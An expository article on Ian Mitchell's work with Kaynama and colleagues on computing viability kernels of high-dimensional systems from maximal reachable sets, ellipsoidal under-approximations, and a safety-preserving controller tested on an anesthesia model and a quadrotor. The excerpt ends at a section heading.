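# Viability kernels and scalable safety-preserving control: the work of Ian M. Mitchell with Shahab Kaynama, Meeko Oishi and Guy Dumont

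## The safety question and the sets that answer it

Viability theory is the branch of control mathematics for systems that must stay within fixed limits using bounded control. Its central object is the viability kernel, the set of states from which some permitted control keeps the system within those limits throughout a given period. Between 2011 and 2015, Ian M. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia (UBC), worked with Shahab Kaynama, Meeko Oishi, Guy Dumont and John Maidens on computing viability kernels for systems with many state variables, where the standard methods run out of memory. They also worked on turning the computed kernels into controllers.

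The set matters because a system can be within its limits now and still be unable to avoid leaving them later. Suppose a cart is one metre from a wall and rolling towards it at 2 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 1 m/s every second. It needs v²/2a = 2 m to stop, so it will hit the wall however it brakes. Similarly, an aircraft can be within its speed and pitch limits when its elevator can no longer move far enough to prevent a stall. A drug pump can have the same problem because it can add drug to the blood but cannot remove any.

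Kaynama (2012), in *Scalable Techniques for the Computation of Viable and Reachable Sets*, gives an example from anesthesia. A model predictive controller regulates a patient's drug level during a 90-minute operation. It plans a short way ahead, applies the start of the plan and then plans again. Its designer had accounted for both the pump's limits and the safe range of the drug level, but the level still spent nearly 20 minutes outside that range. At some point no permitted plan could keep the level in that range, so the optimiser relaxed the constraint. One known remedy is to make every plan end in a state from which the level can be kept safe, which requires the designer to know which states those are.

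### Some input, every input

Write the system as

$$\dot x = f(x,u), \qquad u(t)\in U,$$

where the state x is a list of n numbers (for an aircraft: speeds, pitch angle, pitch rate) and U is the bounded set of permitted inputs. Mild smoothness conditions on f ensure that a starting state and an input signal together fix exactly one trajectory. The safe set K contains the states that satisfy all the safety limits, and τ is the time horizon. Three sets of starting states carry most of what follows.

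The viability kernel of K contains the states from which some input keeps the system in K at all times up to τ:

$$\mathrm{Viab}_{[0,\tau]}(K)=\{x_0 \mid \exists u(\cdot)\ \forall t\in[0,\tau]:\ x(t)\in K\}.$$

The maximal reachable set of a target S contains the states from which some input brings the system into S at exactly time t, wherever it has been in between:

$$\mathrm{Reach}^{\sharp}_{t}(S)=\{x_0 \mid \exists u(\cdot):\ x(t)\in S\}.$$

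The minimal reachable tube of S contains the states from which every input leads into S at some time within the horizon, and that time may differ from input to input:

$$\mathrm{Reach}^{\flat}_{[0,\tau]}(S)=\{x_0 \mid \forall u(\cdot)\ \exists t\in[0,\tau]:\ x(t)\in S\}.$$

Mitchell's 2007 paper *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* established the vocabulary that the later papers use. "Maximal" means that the input is chosen to make the set as large as possible, and "minimal" means that the set contains only the states from which no input allows escape. A "set" refers to a single instant, while a "tube" covers an interval of time.

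Mitchell illustrates the minimal reachable tube with a point that moves right at unit speed, while the control can add a vertical speed of up to one. An unsafe block spans 5 to 7 on the horizontal axis and −2 to 2 on the vertical. A point level with the block's centre needs two time units to clear it, so the tube is the block plus a triangle in front of it with its tip at (3, 0). A point at (4, 0) is outside the block but will hit it whatever the control does. A point at (2, 0) has time to go round, but it would not if the block were twice as tall.

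Real systems also meet wind, and their models are wrong by some margin. When a bounded, unknown disturbance v works against the control, the counterpart of the viability kernel is the discriminating kernel:

$$\mathrm{Disc}_{[0,\tau]}(K)=\{x_0 \mid \forall \rho\ \exists u(\cdot)\ \forall t\in[0,\tau]:\ x(t)\in K\}.$$

Here ρ is a rule that determines the disturbance from the control input up to and including the present moment, but not from future input. This gives the disturbance a slight advantage, which is the cautious choice. (Kaynama's thesis has ρ and u in the opposite order; *Errata* (Kaynama, 2014) corrects this.) With no disturbance, the discriminating kernel is the viability kernel.

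### Reaching K is not staying in K

The maximal reachable set and the viability kernel both require only that some input exist, but they can differ even for a system with no control. Let K be the rectangle |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 2, and let the state make a quarter turn clockwise about the origin at every step, so that (x₁, x₂) goes to (x₂, −x₁). The state (0, 2) goes to (2, 0), outside K, and then to (0, −2), back inside. It is therefore in the maximal reachable set of K for two steps, but not in the viability kernel.

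Two steps make a half turn, which maps the rectangle onto itself, so the maximal reachable set of K at time 2 includes all of K. The viability kernel is only the square |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1, half the area of K, because every state in the other half leaves K at the next step.

Checking more instants fixes the problem here, because the states that are in K both now and after one step form exactly that square. This check can fail when there is a control to choose. Suppose the road forks, and the left branch is unsafe only at step 1 and the right branch only at step 2. The starting state then belongs to the maximal reachable set of K at time 1 (by going right) and at time 2 (by going left, through the obstacle), but neither choice is safe at both times. Having a suitable input for each time doesn't guarantee that one input works for all times. Mitchell proved the matching fact for the minimal constructs,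 that collecting, for each instant, the states that every input forces into the target at that instant can miss part of the tube.

The minimal tube and the viability kernel, on the other hand, are two descriptions of one thing. A starting state lies outside the viability kernel exactly when every input takes the system out of K at some time. That is the definition of the minimal reachable tube with the unsafe states as the target. Writing a superscript c for the complement of a set,

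$$\mathrm{Viab}_{[0,\tau]}(K)=\big(\mathrm{Reach}^{\flat}_{[0,\tau]}(K^{c})\big)^{c}.$$

In the block example, the viability kernel is everything outside the block and its triangle, so computing either set also gives the other. Mitchell compared eight kinds of forward and backward reachability and found that only this backward tube always correctly determines whether an input exists that can keep the system safe.

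The viability kernel cannot be computed exactly for most systems, so it matters whether an approximation is too large or too small. In the quarter-turn example, stretching the square slightly, to |x₂| ≤ 1.1, adds the state (0, 1.1), which goes to (1.1, 0) and breaks the limits. A set that is too large thus labels as safe some states that cannot avoid breaking the limits. If the set is too small, every state in it is still safe, but a controller that relies on it will refuse some harmless states or step in earlier than it has to. The viability kernel should therefore be under-approximated and, by the duality, the minimal tube of the unsafe states should be over-approximated. For this reason, Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems*, set aside the method of occupation measures, which scales well but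 can only produce sets that are too large.

### What a grid costs

The established way to find the kernel is a Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) method, which takes its name from the kind of partial differential equation it solves. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, lay it out from the side of the safe states. Start with a function l(x) that is negative outside K and zero or positive inside, usually the signed distance to the boundary. Then define

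$$V(x,t)=\sup_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{s\in[0,t]}\ l(x(s)).$$

V(x, τ) is the smallest margin along the trajectory under the input that makes this minimum as large as possible. The viability kernel is the set of states x where V(x, τ) ≥ 0.

Nobody has to search through all input signals to find V. At horizon zero V equals l, and the computer then lengthens the horizon a little at a time. For a system that moves in discrete steps, with f(x, u) as the next state, the update fits on one line:

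$$V_{k+1}(x)=\min\Big\{\,l(x),\ \max_{u\in U} V_k\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}.$$

The update sets V at each state to the smaller of the state's present margin and the best value of V among the states its inputs lead to. In continuous time, the slope of V along the direction of motion replaces this look-ahead, and the update becomes the differential equation.

The cap at l(x) distinguishes staying in K from reaching it. Without the cap, V records only whether the system ends in K. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, faced the same problem with an unsafe target set. They treat control and disturbance as two players. If the game is scored only at the final instant, the control can be credited with avoiding the target even when it drives the system into the target and out the other side. They fixed this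 by letting the opposing player freeze the motion at any moment. The resulting method can handle nonlinear dynamics, adversarial disturbances and sets of almost any shape.

What it needs in return is a value of V at every node of a grid that covers the state space, and each further state variable multiplies the number of nodes. Kaynama, Maidens and colleagues (2012), in *Computing the Viability Kernel Using Maximal Reachable Sets*, used 45 nodes per dimension for a reference computation on a four-dimensional aircraft model. Carrying that resolution over to the larger systems in the same series of papers gives:

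| State variables | System | Grid nodes | Memory at 8 bytes a node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | aircraft pitch and speed | 4.1 million | 33 megabytes |
| 7 | patient under anesthesia | 3.7 × 10¹¹ | 3 terabytes |
| 12 | quadrotor | 7 × 10¹⁹ | about 550 million terabytes |

A coarser grid has fewer nodes but blurs the kernel's boundary. Halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of nodes by 8 in three dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve. In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues called four to five dimensions slow but feasible. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a 2026 dissertation, puts the limit at roughly five or six, a gain of about one state variable after two decades of better hardware and software.

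### Fast methods for a different set

Set-propagation methods store a compact description of a shape instead of a grid, and move the shape along the dynamics. An ellipsoid in n dimensions takes n numbers for its centre and n(n+1)/2 for the symmetric matrix that gives its axes, or 90 numbers in twelve dimensions. The papers call these methods Lagrangian and the grid-based ones Eulerian. Mitchell (2015), in *A Summary of Recent Progress on Efficient Parametric Approximations*, traces the terms to fluid dynamics, where an Eulerian scheme computes on a fixed grid and a Lagrangian one moves with the flow. In 2007 Mitchell could already point to set-propagation results in hundreds of dimensions, when nobody had taken grids much beyond four.

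But these methods computed maximal reachable sets. The union of those sets over all instants gives the maximal tube, because "some input" and "some time" can be swapped without changing the meaning. A union does not give the minimal tube or the viability kernel, because swapping "every input" and "some time" does change the meaning, as the fork shows. The one partial exception was linear systems in discrete time, for which researchers could compute the kernel with polytopes, which are bodies with flat faces. But the number of corners and faces grows quickly from step to step. In *Lagrangian methods for approximating the viability kernel in high-dimensional systems*, Maidens, Kaynama and colleagues found the approach infeasible above four dimensions.

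The available tool for computing the viability kernel was slow, but a fast one existed for maximal reachable sets. The team therefore proposed building the kernel from many short maximal reachability computations, intersecting each result with the safe set before starting the next.

### The papers and the people

The practical motivation came from anesthesia, where an interdisciplinary team at UBC was developing automated drug delivery. Dumont held a collaborative health-research grant that helped fund the viability work. The team had models of how patients respond to rocuronium, a muscle relaxant, based on clinical trials with more than 80 people. The system in use was open-loop, meaning it did not adjust the dose by itself from measurements. Kaynama and colleagues expected that regulators would probably want mathematical guarantees of safety for a closed-loop system. Their patient model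 had seven state variables after reformulation, too many for grid-based methods.

Oishi, Mitchell and Dumont supervised Kaynama's doctorate at UBC. In December 2011 the four published a conference paper that used maximal reachable sets to compute the continual reachability set, which is related to the viability kernel. In April 2012, with Maidens as a further author, they presented the link between maximal reachable sets and the viability kernel at the conference Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control (HSCC) in Beijing. Kaynama's thesis of July 2012 added disturbances and a controller. A fuller treatment of the theorem, with Maidens as first author and three alternative set shapes for discrete time, appeared in *Automatica* in 2013. The controller paper was available as a preprint from 2013 and appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in 2015.

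According to the preface to Kaynama's thesis, Kaynama formulated the problem behind the 2012 result, had the idea of expressing the viability kernel through maximal reachable sets, and solved the discrete-time case with help and advice from Mitchell. Maidens solved the continuous-time case, which is harder because a system can leave the safe set and return between two computed instants. Kaynama helped with those proofs, developed the algorithms and ran the simulations, and the three supervisors gave technical and editing feedback. In his 2015 summary, Mitchell likewise credits Kaynama with the ellipsoidal algorithm, and Maidens, working with Kaynama, with a later one based on support vectors. Mitchell had written the Level Set Toolbox, the grid-based software that produced the reference kernels for the 2012 paper.

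## Building the viability kernel from short reachability steps

For a system that moves in discrete steps, the construction of Kaynama and colleagues fits on one line. With a horizon of n steps,

$$K_n=K,\qquad K_{k-1}=K\cap \mathrm{Reach}^{\sharp}_{1}(K_k)\quad\text{for } k=n,\dots,1.$$

The computation runs backwards in time. It starts with K at the last step, finds the states that can move into K in one step, and keeps those that are also in K. These states become the target for the next round. After n rounds, the resulting set, K₀, is exactly the viability kernel.

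To see why, take any state x₀ in K₀. It is in K, and some input moves it to a state x₁ in K₁. That state is also in K, and some input moves it into K₂, and so on. Together, these inputs form one signal that keeps the system in K for all n steps, so x₀ is in the viability kernel. For the converse, suppose that some input keeps the system in K along the states x₀, x₁, …, xₙ. Then xₙ is in Kₙ, because Kₙ is K. The state xₙ₋₁ is in K and can reach Kₙ in one step, so it is in Kₙ₋₁. Repeating this argument back to the start shows that x₀ is in K₀.

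The recursion handles the fork in the road correctly because its targets are nested. The left branch is outside K at step 1 and the right branch leads only to the obstacle, so neither is in K₁. The starting state therefore cannot reach K₁, and the recursion removes it. For the rectangle with the quarter turns, one round finds the square.

An unstable system with one state variable shows how the kernel depends on the horizon. Let

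$$x(t+1)=2x(t)+u(t),\qquad |u|\le 0.5,\qquad K=[-1,1].$$

The state doubles at every step, and the control can then shift it by at most 0.5. A state x can reach the interval [−r, r] in one step if |2x| ≤ r + 0.5, so each round turns a half-width of r into (r + 0.5)/2. Starting from 1, the half-widths are 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, which is 0.5 + 0.5/2ⁿ after n rounds. If the control subtracts the full 0.5 at each step, the state 0.6 goes to 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3. It stays in [−1, 1] for two steps and leaves at the third, which is consistent with 0.6 lying between the half-widths after three rounds (0.5625) and two rounds (0.625).

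The half-widths approach 0.5 but never reach it. At 0.5, full braking just holds the state in place, and beyond that the excess over 0.5 doubles at every step. Every finite-horizon kernel of this system therefore contains states that will fail later. In other systems, two successive sets eventually coincide. All later sets are then the same, so the computation has found the infinite-horizon kernel. Maidens and colleagues saw this within 16 steps when they ran the recursion with polytopes on a system with two state variables.

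### Saint-Pierre's algorithm

The discrete recursion was an old idea in a new form. Patrick Saint-Pierre had published a viability kernel algorithm in 1994, and Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1995), in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hölderian Case*, give its core. Here the upper index counts the rounds, and F(x) is the set of states that the system can be in one step after x:

$$K^{0}=K,\qquad K^{j+1}=\{x\in K^{j}\mid F(x)\cap K^{j}\neq\emptyset\}.$$

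This rule tests one state at a time and keeps it if at least one of its successors is in the current set. To run it on a computer, Saint-Pierre replaced the state space with a grid and applied the test at every node. Maidens and colleagues proved that the recursion with reachable sets produces the same sets. But it operates on the whole set at once, which set-propagation methods do without a grid.

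Saint-Pierre's rule also intersects with the previous set at each step, whereas the newer recursion always intersects with K. In exact arithmetic the results are the same, because each set lies inside the one before it. Maidens and colleagues preferred K because its description is usually simpler and contains no error, while a computed set has already been approximated.

### Leaving and returning between two checks

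In continuous time, a recursion that checks the state only at certain instants can miss a brief exit from K between them. The remedy in the 2012 paper is to keep the state far enough from the edge of K at each instant that it has no time to leave and return before the next one.

Let P be a time partition 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < tₙ = τ, with |P| intervals, the longest of length ‖P‖. Let M be a top speed, meaning that ‖f(x,u)‖ ≤ M for every x in K and every permitted u. Between two checks the state can travel at most M‖P‖. So shrink K by that distance,

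$$K_{\downarrow}(P)=\{x\in K\mid \mathrm{dist}(x,K^{c})\ge M\|P\|\},$$

and run the recursion inside the smaller set:

$$K_{|P|}(P)=K_{\downarrow}(P),\qquad K_{k-1}(P)=K_{\downarrow}(P)\cap \mathrm{Reach}^{\sharp}_{t_k-t_{k-1}}\big(K_k(P)\big).$$

The final set K₀(P) is an under-approximation of the viability kernel for any partition P. As in discrete time, some input takes a state in K₀(P) to K₁(P) at time t₁, another takes it on to K₂(P) at time t₂, and so on, and these inputs together form one signal on [0, τ]. At each check time tₖ, the state is at least M‖P‖ from the outside of K. By a time t before the next check, it has moved at most M(t − tₖ), which is less than M‖P‖, so it is still in K. The speed limit M holds only inside K, but that is enough because the state would have to cross the whole margin inside K before leaving.

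Shrinking K costs some safe states, and finer partitions win them back. Kaynama and colleagues proved that

$$\mathrm{Viab}_{[0,\tau]}(\mathring K)\ \subseteq\ \bigcup_{P}K_0(P)\ \subseteq\ \mathrm{Viab}_{[0,\tau]}(K),$$

where K̊ is K without its boundary and the union runs over all partitions. Take a state from which some input keeps the system strictly inside K. Along that trajectory the distance to the outside varies continuously over a closed stretch of time, so it has a smallest value d, and d is positive. Any partition with M‖P‖ < d then works, because at every check the trajectory lies in the shrunken set and each checkpoint can reach the next. The only states that no partition ever captures are those that can stay in K only by touching its edge. These are usually just the rim of the kernel. But if K narrows to a single point through which the system must pass, every state that depends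 on the passage is lost.

The continuous-time counterpart of the earlier example is ẋ = x + u, again with |u| ≤ 0.5 and K = [−1, 1]. For τ = 1 the true kernel has half-width 0.5 + 0.5e⁻¹ ≈ 0.684. The top speed is 1.5, so a single interval of length 1 requires a margin of 1.5, which leaves nothing of K. The computed half-width is 0.25 with two intervals, 0.629 with ten and 0.678 with a hundred.

Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre approximated the continuous-time kernel from outside. They kept K unchanged and enlarged the set of possible velocities by an amount proportional to the time step. Every real trajectory, sampled at the time steps, is then also a trajectory of the discrete system, so their sets contain the whole kernel. They tried the method on the same unstable dynamics in the plane, where the unlimited-horizon kernel is a disc. Both approaches converge to the kernel as the step shrinks,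 but at any step size a computer can use, the outer sets may include states from which the system cannot avoid breaking the limits.

Both proofs in the 2012 paper hold for nonlinear systems, provided that the system's speed is bounded on K, which is true if f is continuous and K is closed and bounded. Kaynama and colleagues showed in the controller paper that the same recursion under-approximates the discriminating kernel when the reachable sets allow for a disturbance. However, the convergence theorem assumes exact reachable sets and exact intersections, which are rarely available in high dimensions.

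### One ellipsoid per direction

Each round of the recursion requires a reachability step and an intersection, and ideally both would produce shapes from the same family they started with. Polytopes remain polytopes under both operations, but their descriptions grow. Kaynama and colleagues chose ellipsoids, whose descriptions stay the same size. They restricted the algorithm to LTI systems ẋ = Ax + Bu, where K and U are either ellipsoids or replaced by ellipsoids inside them.

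According to *Ellipsoidal Calculus*, part of the manual for the Ellipsoidal Toolbox software that the team used, linear maps and shifts turn ellipsoids into ellipsoids, but sums and intersections generally do not. The reachability step involves a sum because the control can push the state by any amount from a set. The reachability step and the intersection therefore both need an approximation, which must lie inside the true result for safety.

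Alexander Kurzhanski and Pravin Varaiya had already worked out suitable ellipsoids for the reachability step. For each unit vector ℓ, there is an ellipsoid that lies inside the true reachable set and touches its boundary at the point farthest out in the direction ℓ. As the computation moves back in time, the dynamics turn this direction according to ℓ̇ = −Aᵀℓ, and the ellipsoid's centre and shape matrix follow their own differential equations. The union of these ellipsoids over all directions is the reachable set. A finite number of directions gives a smaller union that is usually not convex, which would make it a poor target for the next round.

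The algorithm avoids this by following each direction separately to the end and forming the union only once:

1. Choose a time partition and shrink K to K↓(P), taking an ellipsoid inside it if necessary.
2. Choose a terminal direction ℓ and start with the ellipsoid K↓(P).
3. Propagate the current ellipsoid back over one interval, which gives a single ellipsoid G inside the true reachable set.
4. Intersect G with K↓(P) and replace the intersection with the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it. If the intersection is empty, give up on this direction.
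5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until time 0 and keep the final ellipsoid.
6. Go back to step 2 with the next direction. The output is the union of the ellipsoids kept.

Step 4 is an optimisation problem. Write the unknown ellipsoid as the set of points Hz + q with |z| ≤ 1, so that its volume is proportional to det H. Let q₁, Q₁ and q₂, Q₂ be the centres and shape matrices of the two ellipsoids that intersect. The problem is then to

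$$\text{maximise } \log\det H\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{pmatrix}1-\lambda_i&0&(q-q_i)^{T}\\0&\lambda_i I&H\\q-q_i&H&Q_i\end{pmatrix}\succeq 0,\quad \lambda_i>0,\quad i=1,2.$$

The symbol ⪰ 0 means that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The condition for i = 1 keeps the new ellipsoid inside the first of the two ellipsoids, and the condition for i = 2 keeps it inside the second. This problem is a semidefinite program. Such programs are convex, so any local optimum is also a global one, and the Ellipsoidal Toolbox has a routine for this one.

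The output is still an under-approximation of the viability kernel. Each replacement swaps a set for a smaller one, and a smaller target has a smaller reachable set. So at every round the ellipsoid lies inside the set from the exact recursion, and so does the union over directions.

Kaynama and colleagues expected the cost to be of the order

$$|\mathcal M|\;|P|\;\big(O(R_\delta)+O(S)\big),$$

where |𝓜| is the number of directions, O(R_δ) is the cost of propagating one ellipsoid over one interval, and O(S) is the cost of one semidefinite program. Ten directions and 400 intervals mean 4,000 of each. The number of state variables enters only through the size of the matrices, and the controller paper puts the overall growth at roughly the cube of that number. In a preliminary test on a chain of integrators, Kaynama followed a single direction in systems of up to about 35 state variables and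 needed less than 200 seconds.

For an LTI system, Kaynama's thesis also gives a less wasteful way to shrink K. The distance M‖P‖ allows for the top speed in every direction, but most systems are fast in some directions and slow in others. The thesis instead puts a tight ellipsoid around all the velocities the system can have in K, scales it by ‖P‖, and removes only that much from each side of K. This helps most when K or the range of inputs is off-centre, because a single bound M would then require extremely short intervals.

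### What the inscribed ellipsoid leaves out

The choice of shape reduces accuracy mainly in step 4. For example, if K in the quarter-turn system is an ellipse with half-axes 1 and 2, one turn lays it on its side, and the original and turned ellipses overlap in a rounded square of area 3.71. This overlap is the true viability kernel, because further turns map it onto itself. The largest ellipse inside it is the disc of radius 1, with area 3.14, so the algorithm misses the corners, which make up 15% of the kernel.

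In that example the loss happens only once, because the disc maps onto itself. In general it recurs every round, and each round starts from what the last one left. If every round lost 0.1% of the volume and the dynamics restored none of it, 67% would remain after 400 rounds. Numerical analysts call this build-up the wrapping effect, and Kaynama and colleagues warned that it could make the result excessively conservative over long horizons.

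The convergence theorem does not carry over to the ellipsoid algorithm. In the exact recursion, the only error comes from the margin M‖P‖, which goes to zero as the partition gets finer. With ellipsoids, a finer partition also means more intersections, each of which loses some accuracy. Refining the partition therefore helps only if the loss per intersection falls faster than the number of intersections grows. This is plausible because the set hardly moves over a short interval, so the intersection is already close to an ellipsoid, but the team did not prove it. Their conference slides report that finer partitions lose less accuracy "empirically", and Kaynama's thesis says "at least experimentally".

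The inscribed ellipsoid also removes a convenient stopping test. In the exact recursion, each set lies inside the previous one, and the recursion has converged once a set lies inside its own reachable set. But when one set contains another, the largest ellipsoid in the bigger set need not contain the largest ellipsoid in the smaller one. Kaynama and colleagues point out that the computed sets therefore need not be nested, and that no equivalent test shows when the algorithm has converged. The volume lost in each round is at most the difference between the volumes of the smallest ellipsoid around the intersection and the largest one inside it, and both volumes follow directly from the determinants of the shape matrices. An algorithm could use this bound to choose the intervals as it runs, but the team had not tried this.

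Kaynama and colleagues tested the algorithm on a double integrator, a mass on a line whose acceleration is the control. The state is position and speed, the acceleration is at most 0.25, K is a disc of radius 0.5, and the horizon is 1. They used ten random directions and eight partitions of the horizon into equal intervals. They compared each result with a kernel computed on a grid of 71 × 71 nodes and recorded the share of all grid nodes that were in this kernel but missed by the ellipsoids. Their bound on the speed was M = 0.75, which gives the margins in the middle column.

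| Intervals | Margin M‖P‖ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.058 | 8.7% |
| 21 | 0.036 | 6.1% |
| 34 | 0.022 | 4.2% |
| 55 | 0.014 | 3.6% |
| 89 | 0.008 | 3.0% |
| 144 | 0.005 | 3.0% |
| 233 | 0.003 | 2.6% |
| 377 | 0.002 | 2.4% |

The error never rises, so the extra intersections did no net harm in this test. The errors are larger as a fraction of the kernel than as a fraction of the grid. A disc fills at most 79% of a rectangular grid that covers it, and the kernel is smaller than the disc, so the ellipsoids missed at least 11% of the kernel with 13 intervals and at least 3% with 377.

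Down the table, the margin falls 29-fold but the error falls only 3.6-fold. A straight line fitted to the eight errors against interval length would give an error of about 2% at length zero. Shrinking K cannot explain this remaining error, because the margin would be zero there. The error must come from the ellipsoids, from using only ten directions, or from the coarseness of the reference grid. More directions would probably not remove all of it, because Maidens and colleagues found only a limited improvement when they went from 5 directions to 20 in a similar discrete-time test.

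## A controller that intervenes only when safety is at stake

A safety controller needs both the viability kernel and the input that keeps the system safe. In their controller paper, Kaynama and colleagues obtained this input from the ellipsoids that the offline computation already produces. Any other controller can run the system while the state is inside those ellipsoids, and the safety controller overrides it at the boundary.

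The paper also adds a disturbance to the linear system:

$$\dot x = Ax+Bu+Gv,\qquad v(t)\in V.$$

V is a bounded set, and the matrix G gives the directions in which the disturbance acts. The recursion over short intervals needs two changes to produce the discriminating kernel. M must now bound the system's speed under every permitted disturbance, and each reachability step must keep only the states from which the control can bring the system to the target whatever the disturbance does. The earlier proofs then still apply.

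In the one-variable example ẋ = x + u with |u| ≤ 0.5, the kernel of [−1, 1] over one time unit had a half-width of 0.684. An added disturbance v with |v| ≤ 0.1 can cancel a fifth of the maximum control, which reduces the half-width to 0.4 + 0.6e⁻¹ ≈ 0.621.

### The forced input

For each terminal direction, the offline computation stores an ellipsoid with centre c(t) and shape matrix X(t) for every moment t in every interval. From any state in that ellipsoid, the control can bring the system into the next target on time.

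The controller has two modes. In performance mode, the state is inside at least one stored ellipsoid for the current moment, and every permitted input is allowed. Kaynama and colleagues note that even a model-free reinforcement-learning controller, which learns by trial and error without a model of the system, could choose the input here. If the state leaves one ellipsoid while still inside another, the controller simply switches to the second. Safety mode begins only when the state is inside none of them. The controller must then apply

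$$u_{\text{safe}}=\mu-\frac{Q_UB^{T}p}{\sqrt{p^{T}BQ_UB^{T}p}},\qquad p=X(t)^{-1}\big(x-c(t)\big),$$

where μ and Q_U are the centre and shape matrix of the ellipsoid of permitted inputs. At the boundary, the vector p points straight out of the stored ellipsoid, and the formula picks the permitted input that pushes hardest the other way. In the one-variable example, μ = 0 and Q_U = 0.25, so the formula gives −0.5 at the right-hand edge and +0.5 at the left-hand edge, which is full braking.

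To show that this is enough, Kaynama and colleagues follow the distance d between the state and the moving ellipsoid. With p scaled to length one, their bound amounts to

$$\dot d\ \le\ \Big[p^{T}Bu-\min_{w\in U}p^{T}Bw\Big]+\Big[p^{T}Gv-\max_{w\in V}p^{T}Gw\Big].$$

The offline computation assumed that the control pushes inwards and the disturbance outwards, each as hard as it can. The first bracket measures how far the actual input falls short of the best one, which is zero for the forced input. The second bracket is never positive, because no permitted disturbance exceeds the worst one. The distance starts at zero and cannot grow, so the state stays in the ellipsoid and reaches the next target on time. The margin removed from K keeps the state safe on the way. The controller does not need to measure the disturbance, because the formula for the input does not contain v.

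This guarantee covers only starting states inside the stored ellipsoids. For a state in the true kernel that the ellipsoids miss, Kaynama and colleagues suggest steering towards the nearest ellipsoid. They say this often works in practice but have no proof for it.

### Slowing the clock

The guarantee lasts for the horizon τ used offline. To extend it, the controller selects its ellipsoids with a second clock, which the paper calls pseudo-time. In safety mode this clock must run at normal speed, because the distance argument assumes that the ellipsoids move as computed. In performance mode it may run slowly or stop. The ellipsoid for pseudo-time σ contains states from which the controller can guarantee safety for a further τ − σ, however long the system has been running. If the clock always stops in performance mode, a 2-second guarantee covers 2 seconds of total intervention plus all the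 time between interventions.

If the controller stops the clock, the state tends to drift to the boundary and stay near it, so the controller intervenes more often than it would otherwise need to. A designer who cares more about performance can let the clock run normally and accept a safety guarantee that covers only the original horizon.

Sometimes the guarantee can last forever. Let E be one of the computed ellipsoids and δ the length of the interval before it. The condition is

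$$E\subseteq \mathrm{Reach}^{\sharp}_{\delta}(E),$$

with the reachable set computed for the same terminal direction and allowing for the disturbance. From every state in E, the control can then bring the system back into E after a time δ. The system may leave E in between, but it stays in the union of the ellipsoids stored for that interval, which is a robust controlled-invariant set. The controller runs through the interval, resets its clock and starts again. It needs the ellipsoids of that interval only, and the offline computation can stop as soon as it finds one.

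Kaynama and colleagues tested this on a system with two state variables, using a horizon of 1 second, 100 intervals and one terminal direction. Working backwards, they found that the 94th interval met the condition, and they discarded all the others. In the simulation, the performance controller always applied the lowest permitted input, and the disturbance was random. The state settled into a nearly repeating loop after about 2.5 seconds, with only occasional interventions, and was still safe when they stopped the run at 25 seconds. Storing the ellipsoids for a single 0.01-second interval was therefore enough for unlimited operation. However, an interval that meets the condition may not exist, and for their larger example, a quadrotor, they reported only finite guarantees.

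### Blending the two inputs

A controller that switches at a boundary can switch very fast. Rounding errors, or a disturbance that alternates between pushing outwards and inwards, can move the state back and forth across the boundary. The rapid switching wears out motors and valves. The usual remedy is to require a minimum time in each mode, but that would break the safety guarantee because the safety input might come too late.

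Kaynama and colleagues instead phase in the safety input before the state reaches the boundary. Let φ = (x − c)ᵀX⁻¹(x − c), which is 0 at the centre of the ellipsoid and 1 on its surface. For a chosen α below 1, the controller applies

$$u=(1-\beta)\,u_{\text{perf}}+\beta\,u_{\text{safe}},\qquad \beta=\frac{\varphi-\alpha}{1-\alpha}\ \text{ for } \alpha\le\varphi<1,$$

with β = 0 closer to the centre and β = 1 at or beyond the surface. The blend is a permitted input because the set of inputs is convex, and any permitted input is safe inside the ellipsoid. It is also continuous where performance mode gives way to safety mode. In exact arithmetic, the state approaches the surface without reaching it.

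In high dimensions, the blending zone can fill much of the ellipsoid. With α = 0.9 it begins about 95% of the way from the centre to the surface, but in twelve dimensions this thin outer layer contains 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47% of the volume. A high-dimensional system could therefore spend much of its time with its performance controller partly overridden.

### A quadrotor in wind

The offline computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of state variables. The online computation consists mainly of matrix multiplications and grows with the square. Doubling the number of state variables therefore multiplies the offline computation by about eight and the online computation by about four.

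The test case was a quadrotor with twelve state variables: position, velocity, three angles and their rates of change. It had to stay between 1 and 7 metres above the ground, fly slower than 5 m/s, and keep its roll and pitch within 90°. The wind was a random number between 0 and 0.1, added to the acceleration along all three axes. The performance controller was a linear quadratic regulator, a standard design that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort but does not account for limits. The team clipped its output to the permitted inputs. According to a poster by Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues, *Safety-Preserving Control of High-Dimensional Continuous-Time Uncertain Linear Systems*, the controller's task was to make the vehicle hover at 5 metres.

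From the one starting state the paper reports, the clipped regulator broke the limits after 1.8 seconds. With the safety controller added, the vehicle stayed within them for the required 2 seconds, or for 4.43 seconds with the clock stopped in performance mode. The offline computation used 15 random directions and 200 intervals. It took 35 minutes on a single processor core with 3 GB of memory, or about 0.7 seconds for each reachability step and intersection together.

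For the linear model, the theorem already guarantees safety for the 2 seconds. The simulation also shows that the computed set is not empty in twelve dimensions, that a desktop computer can find it, and that it contains a state from which a standard controller fails. It is weak evidence about real quadrotors. The model is linearised around hovering, so it assumes that all the thrust holds the vehicle up, but at a tilt of 60° only half of it does. The limits allow such tilts, and a disturbance of 0.1 is far too small to cover the error. Random wind is also milder than the worst case, and the regulator was easy to outperform because its design ignored the limits. The paper leaves a comparison with model predictive control to future work.

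### Controllers that sample

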